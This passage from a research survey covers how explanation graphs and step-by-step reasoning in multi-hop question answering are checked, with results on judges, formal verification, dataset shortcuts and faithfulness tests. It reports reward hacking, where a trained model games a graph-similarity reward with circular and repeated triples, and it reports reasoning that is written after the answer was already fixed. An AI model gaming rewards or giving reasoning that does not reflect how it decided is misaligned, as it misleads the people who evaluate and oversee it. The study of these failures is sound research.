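Kohli and colleagues compared these judges with a method that uses a language model only to label whether a set of earlier steps supports a later one. A fixed algorithm then works backward from each step and accepts it only if some set of premises supports it and each of those premises traces back to the question. In the two-city example, the algorithm would accept the final comparison only if it could trace both population figures back to the question.

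| Checker | Good maths steps accepted | Bad maths steps rejected | Good clinical steps accepted | Bad clinical steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 86% | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 46% | 90% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75% | 70% | 93% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99% | 22% | 98% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as a judge | 96% | 53% | 95% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with the graph algorithm | 53% | 79% | 53% | 64% |

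The judges accepted most of the bad clinical steps. Kohli and colleagues attribute this to fluent medical prose that sounds plausible but isn't well supported. They call their own method more reliable, based on a score that penalizes a checker for accepting or rejecting nearly everything. On the clinical steps, their best version scored 0.577 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.560.

That advantage largely disappears if one counts correct decisions. The published rates imply that 160 of the clinical steps were good and 145 were bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged about 67% of them correctly, and the graph algorithm with GPT-OSS-120B about 58%. Accepting every step would have been correct 52% of the time. The algorithm caught more bad steps mainly because it rejected more steps of both kinds, including nearly half the good ones. It also never checks facts, so a conclusion that follows from a false claim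 can pass. Several of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

Some published accuracy figures for judges measure whether the judge's verdict matches the correctness of the answer, not the soundness of the reasoning. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) reports accuracy of 98–100% for reasoning about causes but 20–60% for a category called compositional grounding. The paper counted a judge as correct when it rejected the reasoning behind a wrong answer or accepted the reasoning behind a right one, so a judge that noticed bad reasoning behind a right answer would have lost credit.

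*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checked each step of a model's reasoning on multi-hop questions while the model was still working on the answer, and required each step to be a single triple supported by the supplied passages. When models checked their own steps, average answer accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. With a separate checker trained for the task, accuracy was 8.8 points higher than with the strongest alternative. This suggests that the separate checker caught real errors, although the paper's main results measure answer accuracy rather than the number of faulty steps it found.

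Kwon and colleagues tested only questions for which a program had found a supported path to the gold answer. The program found no such path for 3% of the validation questions in HotpotQA, 7% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 14% in MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset. Some of these questions may have incomplete evidence, and the program may have missed a path in others. Leaving them out makes the checker's task easier than it would be in practice.

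### Translating steps into formal logic

The strictest check translates a step into formal logic and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows from the premises. The earlier audit of gold explanations applied this standard by hand, and language models can now automate much of the work.

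Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, tested 386 human-written arguments from P-FOLIO, a dataset in which annotators recorded the premises behind every step. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the conclusions, and the Z3 solver checked them. Of the 386 arguments, 202 (52.3%) passed in full.

Of the 230 steps that didn't follow from their cited premises, 191 did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so the error was in the recorded links. In an explanation graph, these steps would be gold conclusions with missing or wrong edges, and a system that drew the right edges would lose credit. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to faulty translations and 7 to errors in the dataset's annotations.

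A faulty translation can also let a step pass. Ansari and Liza inspected 50 steps that had passed and found that 46 translations were faithful to the original sentence. In the other four, the solver had approved a statement that the annotator hadn't made. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that a solver can't run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The second kind is more dangerous because nothing signals the error.

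*FaithformBench* (2026) describes a way to find translation errors using Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. A valid step should become a true formal statement, so if Lean verifies a counterexample to the statement, the translation was wrong. This method can test a translator on steps already known to be valid, but not on a new step whose validity is in question. Better reasoning by the model may not reduce these errors much. In *VeriCoT* (2025), letting a model revise its work reduced contradictions and unsupported steps but hardly changed the rate of translation errors.

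### When the score becomes a reward

Researchers also use graph scores to train models, which gives a model an incentive to exploit whatever the score gets wrong. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, studied this with ExplaGraphs and COPA-SSE, a dataset in which a system picks the likelier cause or effect of an event and explains the choice in triples. They first trained FLAN-T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to imitate the gold graphs. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the sum of two rewards:

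- G-BERTScore, which compares the model's graph with the gold graph.
- The output of a second model, which had learned from pairs of graphs to prefer the gold graph to a generated one.

To keep the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, they subtracted a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The results on the ExplaGraphs development set improved considerably:

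| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stance | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Correct stance and well-formed graph | 47.0% | 61.8% |
| G-BERTScore, all cases | 36.1 | 47.5 |
| Accepted by the learned semantic score | 35.2% | 48.5% |

Nearly all of the gain came from graphs following the dataset's structural rules more often. Assuming failed cases count as 0, well-formed graphs averaged a G-BERTScore of about 77 both before and after. The share of well-formed graphs that passed the learned semantic score rose only from 75% to 78%.

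Two assessors also saw little difference between the gold graphs and those generated before and after reinforcement learning. They ranked the three graphs for each of 100 examples without knowing which was which. The average rank was 1.94 for the gold graphs, 1.98 for those from after reinforcement learning and 2.08 for those from before, where random ranking would give 2. The assessors' agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance. They ranked the gold graph last in 75 of 200 rankings, which undermines the second reward's assumption that the gold graph is always better.

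With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the model began to exploit the reward, which is known as reward hacking. For the belief that cosmetic surgery should be banned, it produced two statements that cosmetic surgery is dangerous and two that dangerous things should be banned. It then added a loop in which cosmetic surgery and plastic surgery were each listed as a synonym of the other. A stronger penalty (β = 0.3) gave better results, but Han and colleagues still found repeated triples and empty statements such as "entrapment" being a synonym of "entrapment".

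On COPA-SSE, the training raised the exact-match score for graphs from 8.4 to 12.5. GPT-4, given two worked examples, answered every question correctly but matched none of the reference graphs. The dataset has several explanations for each question, but Han and colleagues used only the highest-rated one as the reference, so some of the graphs that didn't match may have been good explanations.

Graph edit distance was a less effective reward than G-BERTScore in these experiments, but later systems have used it. *GlobalRAG* (2025) trains a model to break a multi-hop question into a graph of smaller goals, and rewards it for matching a gold plan:

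reward = e^(−GED ÷ (nodes + edges in the gold graph))

Applied to the evidence graphs for the two cities, this formula would give the incomplete graph 0.72 and the Los Angeles graph 0.92, so training would favor the graph that compares the wrong cities. GlobalRAG adds a second reward for goals close in meaning to the gold ones. This might reduce the problem but wouldn't necessarily remove it, since Los Angeles and New York are similar too.

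Other rewards depend partly on form. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) rewards, among other things, well-formed graphs with few disconnected parts, but a graph with irrelevant statements can meet both conditions. *TRACE* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that contains the components of a good argument to its rewards for accuracy and length, and reports better performance than with those two alone. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tried a reward for the quality and length of a model's thinking, but it was often unstable and led to reward hacking.

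Rewarding individual steps doesn't ensure that the whole argument holds. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on mathematics. The best-scoring configuration earned a positive reward for 84% of its steps, but only 60% of its solutions were valid as a whole. The test had just 45 questions, but accumulated errors can easily explain the gap. If each step independently has an 84% chance of being right, a three-step solution has a 59% chance of being right throughout.

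Some researchers therefore tie the reward for the reasoning to the answer. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning the facts on a gold path through a knowledge graph, but only if it also picks the right multiple-choice option, so the model gets no credit for listing relevant facts before a wrong answer. However, a model can still earn the full reward by guessing the right option and listing the expected facts. That would not be enough in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), where part of the reward depends on executing the graph.

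## Correct answers that do not depend on the graph

A system can return the right answer and the right evidence without combining that evidence in the way its graph indicates. Sometimes the question allows a shortcut, such as finding the answer in a single passage. In other cases, the model has a side path that lets information reach the answer without passing through the graph.

### A shortcut, step by step

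HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs with each question. Two are the gold paragraphs that the question's writer used, and the other eight are distractors, which a program selected because their wording resembles the question. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, print all ten paragraphs for a question about a nature reserve in the Congo, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the reserve protects. The gold paragraphs contain these facts:

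- L: The Lomako reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo.
- B: The bonobo's former name is "pygmy chimpanzee".

The intended reasoning is Q → L → B → A. But the distractors describe other nature reserves, a national park, some islands and a French commune, so the bonobo paragraph is the only one about an animal. A system that searches for an animal with a former name will find "pygmy chimpanzee" without identifying which animal lives at Lomako.

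The same system can also find L easily, because L shares the words "Lomako", "protect" and "habitat" with the question. If it then draws an edge from L to B, its graph is identical to the gold graph. But the system did not use L to find B, and it would have given the same answer even if the reserve had protected gorillas.

### Answering from one paragraph or one sentence

To find out how often such shortcuts work, Min and colleagues built a model that can't combine information from different paragraphs. The model, which is based on BERT, reads each paragraph separately, proposes an answer, and estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

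The single-paragraph model had an answer F1 of 67.1 out of 100, compared with 69.8 for the best published system listed in the paper. Answer F1 measures the word overlap between a system's answers and the gold answers. The model still scored 52.1 when it saw only five words of each question, starting from the question word. For the bonobo question, those words are "What is the former name".

People can use the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which one entity links the two gold paragraphs. They withheld the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer from one group, which scored 82.1. A group that saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4.

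Min and colleagues also sorted 100 bridge questions by what made a shortcut possible:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had weak distractors, like the bonobo question.
- 26 contained redundant information. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary.
- 8 needed only one fact to begin with.
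- 4 had wrong or ambiguous gold answers.

The single-paragraph model did much worse on questions that compare two numbers, such as the one about Beijing and New York. It scored 54.5 on these, close to what guessing between two options would give.

Better distractors only partly solved the problem. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that fooled the single-paragraph model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining the model with similar distractors raised its score to 60.1, even though it still did not combine paragraphs.

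Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, had a model score each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, while random choice would do so for 5.4%. One question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. A reader is supposed to identify the company as the Oberoi Group first, but the sentence placing the head office of "a hotel company" in Delhi is similar enough to the question to stand out without that step. Finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, so 57.2% probably overstates the share of questions the model could have answered.

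Some questions can be answered without a passage. Chen and Durrett trained a model on WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset, using only the questions and answer options. It answered 59.7% correctly, compared with 64.8% for the best of three published systems that read the passages. The expected type of answer can be enough to identify the correct option. For a question about a man's employer, only one of the options was an organization that could have employed him.

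### Finding the facts separately

These restricted models show that shortcuts exist, but a model that sees all the evidence might not use them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that works on ordinary models. "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, which means finding the answer and the supporting facts without using one fact to find another. For a question with two supporting facts, the test has three steps:

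1. Remove the first fact from the text and record the model's answer, its confidence and the facts it selects.
2. Put the first fact back, remove the second, and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers, and pool the facts selected in both runs.

If the pooled result is correct, the model produced it without receiving the two facts together. In the bonobo example, a model could find "pygmy chimpanzee" when L is missing and select L when B is missing, so the pooled result would contain the right answer and all the gold evidence.

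With more than two facts, the test covers every way of dividing them into two groups, which is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways for n facts, or seven for four facts. A question counts as open to disconnected reasoning if any of these divisions works.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a 2019 language model they had trained on HotpotQA. They attributed only 17.5 points of its 71.9 answer F1 to combining facts. A much simpler neural network got about as many points from combining facts, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from better disconnected reasoning. As a check, they ran the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its score hardly changed when the facts were separated, as expected of a model that can't combine them.

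Finding the evidence without combining facts was even easier than finding the answer that way. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on texts with a fact missing, its pooled selections had an F1 of 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. A system can therefore score highly on evidence selection without combining any facts. Inoue and colleagues designed R4C partly because finding HotpotQA's supporting sentences doesn't fully prove that a system can reason.

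The test can misclassify a model that learned one of the facts in training. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began, and the answer is India. A model that has learned that the Cold War began in 1947 can connect that year to Indian independence even if the sentence with the date is missing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test would count this as disconnected reasoning.

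The test also can't show what a model does when both facts are present, because a model that could answer without combining them may still combine them. The 54.4 points that Trivedi and colleagues attribute to disconnected reasoning are best read as the part of the score that XLNet could have earned without combining facts. The figure doesn't show which answers XLNet actually reached that way.

### Datasets designed to prevent shortcuts

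Designing a dataset without shortcuts is hard. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, concludes that the dataset "ensures multi-hop reasoning". But in *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer 2WikiMultiHopQA questions from separated facts, and the model scored 63.4.

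They begin with some arithmetic about why shortcuts are attractive. Suppose a model answers any single step correctly with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. Then:

- working through all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ;
- skipping to the last step succeeds with probability up to r, however many steps there are.

If a system gets each reasoning step right with probability p = 0.8, a chain of four steps succeeds at most 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time is the better strategy. A dataset should therefore keep the shortcut's success rate, r, below pᵏ, where k is the number of steps.

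MuSiQue's questions combine simpler ones from existing datasets. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before combining two questions, Trivedi and colleagues checked that models couldn't answer the first without its passage. They also blanked out the linking name in the second ("Who succeeded ___?") and checked that models couldn't answer it from ten paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter.

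The final dataset has about 25,000 questions, each with two to four steps and 20 paragraphs. The training questions share no component question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions. With an ordinary random split instead, a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5, compared with 3.4 on the final dataset.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
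|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model trained to answer from separated facts | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Shortcuts work less often on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the same type of model also scored lower on MuSiQue when it saw all the facts together (47.3, compared with 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA). On both datasets, the score with the facts separated was about 80% of the score with them together. These results therefore don't show that shortcuts make up a smaller share of what the model can answer on MuSiQue.

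The effect of question length is more informative. A model that answered the component questions in order scored 57.9 on questions with two steps, 47.9 with three and 28.1 with four, apparently because its errors accumulated from step to step. A model that produced the answer directly scored about 42 at all three lengths. That would make sense if it often skipped to the last step, although other differences between the questions could contribute.

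### Recall in newer models

The models in these tests learned the task from a dataset's training questions. Large language models have also learned much of Wikipedia, which HotpotQA and MuSiQue both draw on, so they can sometimes answer without any document. *GRASP* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on HotpotQA with no passages, but much worse on MuSiQue. It also says that HotpotQA is increasingly seen as nearly solved.

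MuSiQue is becoming easier to answer from memory too. In *Hi-Q*'s (2026) tests without passages, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 39.7 on HotpotQA, 28.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue. GPT-5, a stronger model, scored 37.6 on MuSiQue. The dataset is also fixed and public, so its questions and answers may enter training data, as *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) points out.

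When GPT-5 wrote search queries for Hi-Q, it often named linking entities that no retrieved document had mentioned. This could make a graph misleading. A model that has already learned which animal lives at Lomako can search for the bonobo immediately. If the system later retrieves L as well, the edge from L to B will make it look as if the system found the bonobo through L rather than through the model's memory.

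A model that answers from memory might still reason in steps, by recalling both facts and combining them. But there is evidence that models often skip steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason internally, describes models associating the subject of a question directly with its final answer. When researchers removed questions that models could answer this way, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

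Other results suggest that newer models do combine documents when a question requires it. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) placed the needed documents at different positions among the 18 documents in the prompt. Across five models, accuracy dropped to the level of whichever needed document was hardest for the model to detect. This would be surprising if one document were usually enough. Models that reason at length before answering did as well with long, distracting texts as with the needed documents alone.

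A dataset that records intermediate answers can show which step in a particular chain a system gets wrong. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 questions with four steps each, and experts reviewed the answer to every step. If a system gets the second step wrong and the final answer right, it probably didn't follow the recorded steps. Correct answers to all four steps are weaker evidence that it followed them, since a model may be able to answer each step separately without using those answers to reach the final one.

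### The side path in models with a knowledge graph

On ReasonGraphQA, a retrieval method that builds no graph led to nearly as many correct answers as one that does. Researchers can test dependence on a graph more directly with models that receive a knowledge graph as input, by replacing the graph and checking whether accuracy changes. Many of these models answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, using facts from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph of ordinary concepts. They are usually tested on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

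Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, examined two such models, QA-GNN and MHGRN. Both score each answer option in four steps:

1. A text encoder, the language model RoBERTa-Large, converts the question and the option into a list of numbers.
2. A program extracts up to 200 related concepts from ConceptNet, along with the edges between them.
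3. A graph encoder, a neural network that passes information between connected concepts, converts this smaller graph into a second list of numbers.
4. A final network combines the two lists into a score.

The system chooses the option with the highest score as its answer. To explain that answer, developers select the edges with the highest attention weights, which determine how much each edge contributes inside the graph encoder. These edges serve as the explanation graph.

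The side path runs from the text encoder directly to the final network. RoBERTa can answer many of these questions from what it learned in training, and the information it sends along this path doesn't appear among the ConceptNet edges. Aglionby and Teufel therefore argue that a graph extracted from the graph encoder is necessarily incomplete. Choosing edges by a better method can't fix this, because the missing facts were never in the graph encoder.

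Both models also feed information from the text into the graph encoder. MHGRN uses it only to weight paths through the graph. QA-GNN adds it as an extra node that exchanges information with the concepts, so a conclusion RoBERTa has already reached can spread through the graph even if no ConceptNet edge records it.

### Replacing the graph

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly, so as a proxy Aglionby and Teufel measured accuracy after giving each question a graph extracted for a different question. If the graph encoder does most of the reasoning, accuracy should fall to chance. They also changed the models in two ways. The first change removes the direct connection from the text encoder to the final network. The second also freezes the text encoder, so it can't adapt to the task during training.

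| Correct answers | CommonsenseQA, right graphs | CommonsenseQA, wrong graphs | OpenBookQA, right graphs | OpenBookQA, wrong graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.3% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| QA-GNN, connection removed | 64.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.5% | 19.5% | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| MHGRN | 69.7% | 69.1% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| MHGRN, connection removed | 24.7% | 19.6% | 42.6% | 32.0% |
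| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.5% | 19.8% | 41.0% | 36.0% |

The figures are averages over ten training runs. Replacing the graphs made no significant difference to either original model. (Aglionby and Teufel give chance as 25% for both datasets, but CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so chance there is 20%.)

However, they trained separate models with the wrong graphs, and that training would have favored ignoring the graphs. The experiment shows that this kind of model can reach the same accuracy without a useful graph. A model trained with the right graphs may still have used them for some of its answers.

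An earlier experiment avoids this problem. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained models on the original ConceptNet, left them unchanged, and then altered the graph. They tried simple random changes as well as a program that learned, through reinforcement learning, to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping the model's accuracy high. The table shows their results for MHGRN with a smaller text encoder:

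| Graph at the time of answering | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced by the least plausible ones | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Edges moved to unrelated concepts | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the learned program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Text-only model, no graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |

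On OpenBookQA, even deleting almost all of ConceptNet had little effect on accuracy. MHGRN was 6 points more accurate than the text-only model, and it kept 4.4 of those points when Raman and colleagues replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros. Most of the advantage therefore didn't depend on having the graph's facts when the model answered. Training with the graph encoder may have helped the rest of the model learn.

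On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple changes removed MHGRN's whole advantage over the text-only model, so MHGRN must have used the graph for some questions. The learned program preserved about half the advantage, even though its changes often made no sense. For a question about a man who chose not to print his cards, it changed "print is the opposite of handwritten" to "print does not desire handwritten".

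Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the graph as a person would. But the learned program changed only the relations, so "print" and "handwritten" remained connected. The model may have relied on which concepts were connected and ignored how they were related. *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* (Zhai and Zubiaga, 2023) discusses earlier work that supports this, in which counting the types of edges in the graph worked about as well as complex graph encoders. If the model did ignore the relations, the graph still affects the answer, but the relations written on its edges don't explain how.

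Three people rated how relevant MHGRN's most highly weighted paths were to the question and answer, for questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the average rating was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the raters agreed with each other only slightly.

### Closing the side path

Aglionby and Teufel's changes made the models depend more on the graph. With the connection removed and the text encoder frozen, QA-GNN's accuracy fell to about chance when it was given the wrong graphs. But its accuracy with the right graphs also fell, from 70.3% to 30.5% on CommonsenseQA, so a developer who made these changes would get a more faithful explanation but a much worse model. Aglionby and Teufel also warn that attention weights may not identify the edges that matter, so the method of extracting the explanation needs its own test.

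More faithful graphs don't necessarily agree better with gold graphs. *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, a 2025 University of Cambridge thesis, compared faithful explanations from two models with explanations people had built. The average normalized graph edit distance was 0.81, where 0 would mean identical graphs. The thesis concludes that the models used different facts from people. The people's agreement with each other on which facts were necessary was also only 0.34.

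Zhai and Zubiaga tried to make the graph encoder more influential without losing accuracy. They first needed a measure that compares individual answers, because overall accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, as long as the gains and losses cancel out. Their measure, LM-KG fidelity, compares the full model with a version whose text encoder they have disconnected:

fidelity = questions on which both versions choose the same option ÷ all questions

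Low fidelity suggests that many of the answers come from the text encoder. It may also mean that the disconnected version performs badly because the model was never trained in that form.

The remedy is to train the model in that form too. Zhai and Zubiaga's method, LKDA, adds a second term to the usual training objective:

training loss = error on the correct answer + λ × difference between the two versions' answer probabilities

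The number λ controls how strongly training pushes the two versions to agree. The test results were:

| | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 39.8% | 98.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 40.7% | 98.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 51.0% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 45.5% | 98.0% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
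| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 62.7% | 99.6% | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 73.0% | 97.4% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

GreaseLM is a later model that mixes text and graph information more closely than QA-GNN. (Zhai and Zubiaga's text puts QA-GNN's initial fidelity on CommonsenseQA at 75.7%, but their table and the 58.9-point gain they report both imply 39.8%.)

These results are much better than those of the earlier changes, but fidelity is high partly because the models were trained for it. Two versions of a model can also choose the same option for different reasons. For example, the text encoder might pick an answer by a shortcut while the graph encoder learns to predict that choice. The side path also remains open in the full model. A developer could close it by using only the disconnected version. For QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, the full model is 80.0% accurate and the two versions agree on 98.0%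 of questions, so the disconnected version must be between 78% and 82% accurate.

Zhai and Zubiaga also removed information from the concepts with the highest attention weights. When they removed a tenth of it, the original QA-GNN was about as accurate as before, while the LKDA version's accuracy fell by around 10%. The LKDA version also lost accuracy faster than when they removed concepts at random, so its attention weights seem to identify concepts that matter to it. Like the averages for ExplaGraphs, this result doesn't show whether any particular answer depended on its graph.

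## Testing whether the graph produced the answer

Average accuracy over a dataset can't show whether a particular answer depended on its graph. An intervention test starts from a single answer. The tester changes the system's graph g into a different graph g′, keeps the question fixed, and has the system answer again using g′. The change should make g′ imply a different answer, so that there is a definite result to look for. Over many questions, this gives a rate:

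following rate = answers that move to the one g′ implies ÷ answers tested

In the two-city example, the tester could lower Beijing's population in E2 from 21.886 million to 5 million. g′ would then imply that the answer is New York, which has 8.51 million inhabitants. The tester should also try a change that doesn't affect the meaning, such as reordering the sentences. If reordering changes the answer just as often, the system is reacting to the disturbance rather than to the population figure.

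### What each outcome means

If the answer stays "Beijing", the system may never have used the graph, but there are other possibilities. The original text, with the correct population, may still be in the system's input. The language model may have learned in training that Beijing has about 22 million inhabitants and used that figure instead of 5 million. Or it may have used the new figure but compared the two numbers wrongly. Hiding the original text keeps the system from reading the correct population there, and using invented cities keeps the model from relying on populations it learned in training.

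The graph itself can also contain redundant evidence. Suppose it had a second path to the answer through E5, the statement that Beijing has more inhabitants than any city in the United States. Changing E2 alone would leave that path intact, so the answer could stay the same even if the system had used both paths. The tester would have to change E2 and E5 together.

If the answer changes to "New York", the system can use the graph's content, but this doesn't show how it reached its original answer. A model that already favored Beijing before choosing evidence to support it could still switch after reading a different figure. A third answer, such as "Shanghai" or "not enough information", shows that the edit affected the model, but not that the model followed the new graph.

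*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter standard for models that write down their reasoning before steering a car. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the written reasoning must produce a right turn, and the camera images must influence the steering only through that reasoning. Foutter and colleagues point out that checking whether the written steps agree with each other and with the action is not enough, because a model can write consistent reasoning while computing its action in some other way.

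By this standard, a question-answering system would fail if it still consulted the original passages, even if only to catch errors in its graph. If the graph gives Beijing's population as 5 million, rejecting that figure is sensible, but then the graph alone doesn't determine the answer.

### Deleting and corrupting written reasoning

Different kinds of change answer different questions:

| Change | In the two-city example | What it tests |
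|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove E2 | Whether the answer needs that evidence |
| Corruption | Change 21.886 million to 5 million | Whether the answer follows the content of the evidence |
| Planted hint | Add that a professor thinks the answer is New York | Whether the explanation mentions something that changed the answer |

Much of the later work on language models builds on two papers from 2023, one on planted hints and one on deletion and corruption. In the latter, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For the deletion test, they cut off the model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gives its final answer before most of the reasoning, the rest of the reasoning was probably post hoc.

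For the corruption test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written figure.

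Lanham and colleagues turned the results into scores that are 0 when the change never affects the answer and rise the more often it does. These are four of the eight tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Deletion score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
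| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% on the science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its reasoning for tasks it couldn't do otherwise. That would also fit the earlier finding that a model could lose nearly all of its knowledge graph and still do about as well on OpenBookQA. But a model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the model's answers but made them only one point more accurate.

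Both tests can mislead. A chain that stops halfway is unusual input for a language model, and the answer may change for that reason alone. In the corruption test, the model writes the rest of the chain itself, so it can correct the mistake. The answer then stays the same even though the model relied on its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with rows of dots, and accuracy was no better than with no chain. The benefit of reasoning therefore didn't come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the chain made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. They regard each test as ruling out one way the chain could be unfaithful, not as proof that it is faithful.

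### Removing edges in ExplaGraphs

The edge importance score that Saha and colleagues used for ExplaGraphs also relies on deletion, but it measures whether edges are informative to a RoBERTa model that did not write the graph. The score is the average share of a graph's edges whose removal makes this model less confident in the correct stance. In the stance-first arrangement, the system fixes the stance before T5 or BART writes the graph, so removing an edge can't affect the original stance. Testing the system itself would require using the graph-first arrangement, removing an edge, and querying the model that had produced the stance.

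The score's second weakness is that it counts any fall in confidence, however small. If removing an edge raised or lowered the confidence at random, about half of all edges would pass. The published scores are lower, from 10.0% for the weakest system to 46.8% for the annotators' graphs, but they include the cases that failed the stance and structure checks. If those cases count as 0, the share of important edges in the remaining graphs was close to half: about 51% for annotators, 54% for T5 with the stance first, and 42% for the model built for the task. People judged most of the annotators' graphs correct and most of T5's incorrect, so the score doesn't separate good graphs from bad ones.

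### Editing checklists, traces and causal graphs

Corruption is most informative when the tester knows exactly which answer g′ implies. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items as true or false, and the grade follows from the items' weights. Changing whether an item is marked true or false therefore implies a particular new grade.

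They tested 12 language models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. These are the averages over all 12:

| Task | Edited structure | Answer matched the model's own structure | Answer matched the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Yes-or-no sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact (checking claims against a table) | Table query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
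| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Record of the program's steps | 46% | 30% | 23% |

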